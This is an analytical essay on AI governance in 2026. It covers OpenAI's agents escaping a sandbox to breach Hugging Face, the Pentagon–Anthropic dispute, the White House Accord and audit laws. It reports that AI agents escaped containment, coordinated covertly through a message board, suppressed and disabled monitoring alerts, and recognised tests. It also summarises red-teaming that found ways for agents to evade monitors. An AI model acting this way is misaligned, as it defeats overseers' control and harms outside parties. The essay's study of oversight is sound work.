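OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the break-in, and one more to discover its own part in it sooner.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the board. |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
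| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in the research systems. | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack a day later. |

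The agents had a new message board by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. Hugging Face, meanwhile, detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing where it came from.

### Why the existing rules did not prevent it

OpenAI lacked some of the rules it needed for models still in development or internal use. Under its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, but only a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development too. On 7 August, after the break-in, OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group, the framework's internal review body, mainly recommends safeguards for deployment, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian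 and European law, applies to models in internal use only "in some cases".

State law had a similar gap. California requires the largest developers to tell its emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. A duty to report would not have stopped the first attack, but regulators might have learned about earlier escapes.

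California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring. The agreement required, among other things, that an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A committee that reviews models one at a time could easily miss a danger that arises when hundreds of agents pool their work.

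It is harder to show that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI had an incident response plan, and its staff investigated the alerts. The company now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The old procedures evidently left a lot to the judgement of whoever was on call.

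The most serious mistake was to assume that the sandbox would contain the models, which led OpenAI to run them with fewer safeguards. Safety frameworks that concentrate on release and laws that exempt safety tests depend on the same assumption. Developers also have to choose the precautions for a safety test before they know how dangerous the model is, because the test is how they find out.

Other tests had the same weakness. On 29 July the evaluation company Irregular notified OpenAI of a hacking exercise in which the models were told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and the fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real internet domain.

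OpenAI already had control methods that could have helped. In a test it designed afterwards, a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also had a system that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not use it on the original tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident. Still, this was largely a failure to use known methods in the right place. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and there is no direct evidence that pressure from rivals led to that choice.

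### The two pauses

OpenAI immediately suspended its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

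OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's chain of thought does not always accurately reflect its goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company designs its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

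The new safeguards did not prevent another lapse, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During this pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because AI models behave in new ways as they become more capable.

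In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline training environment. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the environment's defences, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for a developer to learn of such weaknesses from its own testers than from another company's security team, but the results also show how hard these models are to contain.

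### The November safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, use by staff, and release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training has no live internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The process now includes safety cases.

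These measures correct the assumption that a model can do no harm before release, but the 35-second limit addresses only part of the July failure. Under the August procedure, an hour could pass between the first detection and a decision to pause. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert and knew which test had caused it, but staff let the run continue, so a faster way to stop it would have made no difference. The automatic stop is more useful because it does not depend on anyone's judgement, but it works only if the monitoring detects the escape.

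OpenAI wrote these rules and can change them. Outside assessors placed in the company can examine some of its work, but OpenAI decides whether to pause and when to resume.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones.

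General laws on nuisance and deception therefore gave the state a way to act where its AI law had not required a report. But a court acts after the harm, and it would have to decide which safeguards were necessary, and engineers do not yet agree on that. If they had a reliable method of containment, a judge could just ask whether OpenAI had used it.

Bonta also says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI can reply that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. This defence is reasonable for the first escape in May but much weaker for July, because by then OpenAI had found that the package service was compromised, repaired it and restarted the same kind of test.

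OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives this some support, reporting that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. But as of July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. If the problem is common, that is a good argument for a rule covering every developer, but it does not show that OpenAI took enough care.

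The suit could also make companies less open. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A rival could conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Mandatory reporting would reduce this incentive to stay silent. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers examine the worst. One commenter on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access and argued for powers closer to those of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

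### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest form of Bostrom's worry, that competition leaves a developer no time to stop. OpenAI stopped important work twice within about three months and remained a leading company. However, the pauses totaled roughly 25 days, about a seventh of the six months in Bostrom's example and less than the two-month gap between the leading American developers in the spring.

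OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, shows that OpenAI had still launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the first pause. Demand for Astra was then so high that the company ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI might therefore have had another profitable use for some of the computing power that a training pause frees.

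Monitoring is a continuing burden, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Suppose this made all of OpenAI's research take 1.2 times as long, which overstates the effect because much of its computing does not need this monitoring. With tenfold annual progress, the earlier formula gives ln 1.2 / ln 10, or 0.08 years. The safety tax would be about four weeks of lead, so a developer two months ahead would still be ahead.

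OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had taken control of its own computers, and continuing as before would have risked its research and reputation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Former researchers were issuing public warnings, and some employees had resigned. A company may be much less willing to pause for a danger that falls mainly on outsiders or has not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

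### Whether rivals slowed down

There is little sign that rivals matched the first pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The frontier companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" development, but Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic's delay came two months after OpenAI's second pause ended, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's restraint led to Anthropic's.

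OpenAI also announced the first pause only after its two weeks had ended, so rivals could not respond to it as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that by September OpenAI was asking for the whole race to slow. Altman told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers.

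On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a more formal arrangement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, whereas under common rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and making the first safety check a test of whether people can monitor the model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass the check. Until there is a way to measure whether people can monitor a model, each developer could decide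 for itself that it had passed.

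## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who decides what a controllable system does

Sandboxes and monitors help a developer make an AI system do what the developer wants, but they can't resolve a disagreement between the developer and a customer about what the system should do. Bostrom defines the control problem only in terms of what a system's designers intend, yet most people who instruct AI systems did not design them. In 2026 two US courts had to rule on such a conflict. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

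### Two limits, for different reasons

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 they started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

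In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its head, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

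The objection to autonomous weapons is largely that nobody can yet make Claude dependable enough, so enough progress on the control problem would remove most of it. The objection to surveillance would mostly remain, and might grow stronger, because a system that reliably followed instructions would be better at watching people.

### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin points out that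 these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Carrying out either threat would have weakened Anthropic's say over how the military uses Claude.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred all military contractors from doing any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

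### What Anthropic could change

Much of the legal argument was about what a developer can do to a model that a customer is already running. Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to refuse some requests, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, however, the monitoring cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the results. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

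Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly train its own moral views into a later version.

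That remaining fear is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. Testers learn how a model behaves on the prompts they try, and nobody can reliably rule out a hidden tendency that appears only in other circumstances. Accepting the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed this risk, as the government acknowledged, and neither would switching to another company. Better interpretability might remove it, because the department could then inspect a model instead of trusting the people who trained it. The dispute was therefore partly a result of the unsolved control problem.

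The government also relied on two incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

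Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 is more awkward for Anthropic. He says the company's leaders told him the department could get an exception to one of the limits by calling Anthropic in real time. Lin treats this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation would see a rule that requires a company executive's permission as a veto.

### Two statutes and two results

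Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The laws define the term in similar but not identical words.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
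| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the news site MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

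Lin's final judgment in August went further than her injunction. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and she found no evidence that Hegseth had seriously considered any. The government admitted that no statute authorised the order that barred contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

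### The appeals court on power over a model

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk, because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

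The result depended heavily on how the majority read two verbs. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task has manipulated its design to deny a function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

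The majority also responded to the evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. It reasoned that the company shapes every new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models that "remain trapped in amber". This is a strong point because models improve quickly. At the rate of progress Mozilla reports for closed models, a military that kept the same model for 11 months would have one that could handle tasks only a quarter as long as the newest model could. The Pentagon can test and reject each new version, but it cannot keep doing so without falling behind.

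Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and covers only intentionally subversive acts that rely on deception. She wrote that on the majority's reading, any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would certainly count as manipulating its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

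The majority's definitions also seem to cover ordinary safety training. When Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, it designs the model to decline a request. A developer whose training reliably makes a model follow restrictions therefore fits the definitions better than one whose training often fails. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the product was necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work, but the majority let him make what it called "a clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude.

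Anthropic's power over Claude counted against it, and so did the limits of that power. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two courts disagreed about motive as well as the meaning of the statutes. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon acted because the company had refused a contract term. Michael's memo supports both views, because it complains about Anthropic's terms of service and also its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The refusal is probably enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude, but not why it banned contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, or why Trump and Hegseth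 announced the punishment on social media before officials had prepared the legal findings. Lin's account fits those facts better.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters of the request include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary although congressional records point to a narrower purpose.

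The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the section 4713 designation stands, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

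### What "all lawful uses" permits

A clause that allows all lawful uses restricts the military only as much as the law does, and the law gives the military a lot of discretion over both disputed uses.

No US statute bans autonomous weapons outright. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define how much judgment is appropriate. Senior officials have to review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The laws of war also apply, so an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians whether or not a person chose the target. The department can change the directive without asking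 Congress.

The law on surveillance is stricter but has a large gap. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and federal agencies generally need a court order to intercept Americans' communications inside the country. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police normally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But similar information is for sale. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought commercial phone-location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for this.

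Until recently, the cost of labour limited what agencies could do with such data. Suppose an analyst needs a day to assemble one person's movements, contacts and purchases into a profile. A thousand analysts working 250 days a year would need almost 1,400 years to cover 340 million people. If an AI system could do the same work for a dollar a person, profiling the whole population would cost $340 million. Each purchase of data and each profile might be lawful, even though no legislature had voted to profile the whole population. This is the strongest version of Amodei's argument that the law was not written with AI in mind.

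If Congress wrote the two limits into law, an "all lawful uses" clause would exclude both uses, and no company would need a veto. Courts would still have to enforce the law, which is difficult when the surveillance is secret and the people affected do not know they have grounds to sue.

### Public authority or a private veto

The best argument for the government is accountability. Voters can remove a president, but they did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief in the D.C. Circuit that supported the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Katsas, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), raised the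 practical risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The next company to hold such a veto might also have much worse values than Anthropic's.

Anthropic's best argument is that a seller may choose what to sell if it is open about its terms. The Pentagon knew about the limits for about two years and could have bought from someone else. Anthropic also knows things about its models that a customer does not. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave", including the ways they fail. This knowledge is a good reason to listen to a developer about autonomous weapons, but it is less relevant to surveillance, where the main question is what a government should be allowed to know about its citizens. Anthropic has no special expertise on that question, though it has the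 ordinary right to refuse to take part.

The argument from accountability is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. Elections hold a government to account only if citizens can organise and speak without fear, and mass surveillance can make that harder. An entirely obedient AI system would also serve a leader who wanted to hold on to power illegally. Still, a company is an unreliable safeguard against these abuses. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, so it depended on the department to keep to the limits or on somebody to report a breach. This made its "veto" weaker than Hegseth claimed and limited how well it could protect the public.

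Some commentators fault both sides. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts that Claude poses "some concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government, but concludes that Hegseth's designation went beyond what the statutes allow and that the required findings do not hold up. On this view, the Pentagon was entitled to worry about depending on a supplier with its own red lines, but should have responded by ending the contract. Lin agreed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

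### Rival suppliers

It is hard for one company to maintain a limit on how the Pentagon uses its AI when the Pentagon can choose another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto. Under Hegseth's January memorandum, any company that signs a new AI contract with the department should have to accept the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time that Anthropic lost its place. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His description needs some caution because he was criticising a competitor that had just benefited from Anthropic's loss.

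The incentives resemble those in the race models. If several companies can do the work, those that insist on more conditions lose business to those that insist on fewer. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Some employees of OpenAI and Google saw the danger to themselves and filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic. A shared refusal by all the leading developers would be more effective than one company's, but it would also put more public decisions in private hands, which is the government's complaint.

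A company with something its rivals lack has more bargaining power. In April 2026, while the section 4713 designation was in force, Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about working together on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. News reports from about the same time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Such an advantage may not last long. By September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, so a government that wanted those abilities could get them from another company.

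## The White House Accord and audit laws: rules that depend on measuring safety

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI.

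Under the Accord and several recent laws, developers measure how dangerous their systems are, and someone else can see or check the results. How much this helps depends on the state of control research, because an auditor can report only what the available tests can reveal.

### What the companies promised

Under the Accord, each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways
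- give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work and that staff fix any problems
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results

The promise to monitor models during training improves on the rules that applied to OpenAI in July, which were weakest for models still in development. But the external auditor only checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and so far each company decides what its controls are meant to do. A weak monitor could therefore pass the audit if it worked as designed.

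Minimum standards would help, and the companies have agreed to a date for them. (The White House now lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.) The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed at a 3 December meeting to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. An auditor could therefore work for a month before there is a common standard to audit against.

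The Accord has no penalties, sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and does not require them to publish the audit results. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he still opposes federal legislation. The text does allow for the promises to become law later, and Zuckerberg described the agreement as "a start".

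*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, was friendlier, calling the framework "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

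### State laws and the European code

Three American states have gone further than the Accord by making some duties compulsory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act also imposes legal duties, and developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply.

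| | What developers must assess | What they must publish or report | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Models' abilities and alignment, during training and deployment | Nothing to the public | An external auditor assesses the company's controls |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit, but developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
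| New York, RAISE Act | Similar risks | A safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar risks | Broadly as in California | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, with tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | A framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and serious incidents within two to 15 days | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |

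The reporting deadlines could matter a great deal. OpenAI had its first alert about the agents' message board on 27 June, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. If the law had covered that alert, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by 30 June, ten days before the attack began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. But no deadline helps if the law covers only incidents that have already done serious harm, which was the gap in California's law.

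Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers can meet some of their duties under each of the three state laws by following substantially equivalent federal standards. If Congress wrote the Accord into law, the federal version could therefore replace part of the state rules. Whether that made the rules stricter would depend largely on the standards the companies are now drafting.

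### What auditors cannot yet measure

All these rules assume that somebody can measure safety. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the tools that regulators would need and mostly do not have. These include reliable model evaluations, ways to give outsiders access to a model, methods for verifying developers' claims about a model's properties, and audits whose results other people can verify. The paper gives the example of watermarks, hidden signals that mark a text or image as AI-made, which policymakers took up before anyone knew whether the methods were good enough for what they wanted.

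Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer, so their subject lies on the border between the control problem and the governance problem. They warn that some of the tools would conflict, since giving many people access to a model can make the model harder to secure. They also say that solving every problem on the list would not solve AI governance.

Dangerous abilities are easier to test for. A model that builds a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, or it may not have tried. Testers therefore have to work hard to bring out everything a model can do, which is why OpenAI switched off some safeguards for its July tests. Even a clear result can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic found when its models passed biology tests that may be a poor guide to what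 they can do in a real laboratory.

Testing how a model is inclined to behave is much harder. Suppose an auditor gives a model n tasks and it never misbehaves. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below that. With 3,000 tasks, the limit is one in a thousand, so a model that passes the audit and handles a million tasks a day could still misbehave a thousand times a day.

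That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of the 3,000 tasks then provide evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. If the model recognises every test, the clean record provides no evidence about ordinary use. The auditor would not normally know which of these situations applied.

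The *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts published in February 2026, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that the evaluation company Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had seen no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results were weak evidence either way.

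Many tests are contrived, and an honest model might notice this and behave no differently. But an auditor who sees only good behaviour cannot tell an honest model from one that behaves well only because it is being tested. Researchers can make the tests more realistic, or compare a model's test results with records of its real work. They can also use interpretability to look for signs that the model has recognised a test, and check whether its behaviour changes when they suppress those signs. These methods are not yet reliable enough to support a certificate of safety.

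Overseers also have to understand what they oversee. Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that AI models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. That is a fair point, but complexity is equally a reason to doubt what the companies conclude about their own models. Oversight will get harder if AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. An inspector who cannot follow that research would have to trust the developer's explanation, or use another AI system to check it and then find a reason to trust that system.

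The US government has been trying to build its own expertise. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements in May that let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluate companies' models before release. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. Fall had just replaced a director who was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job. Scientific methods take a long time to develop, and such turnover is likely to slow that work.

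### Assessors inside the companies

Outside experts can learn more about a model by working inside the company that makes it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

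OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Deep access has already revealed problems that reading published documents could not have. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports on a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and they found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when they started. A regulator who had asked in early July whether OpenAI monitored its agents would have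 been truthfully told "yes" and would not have learned about most of these problems.

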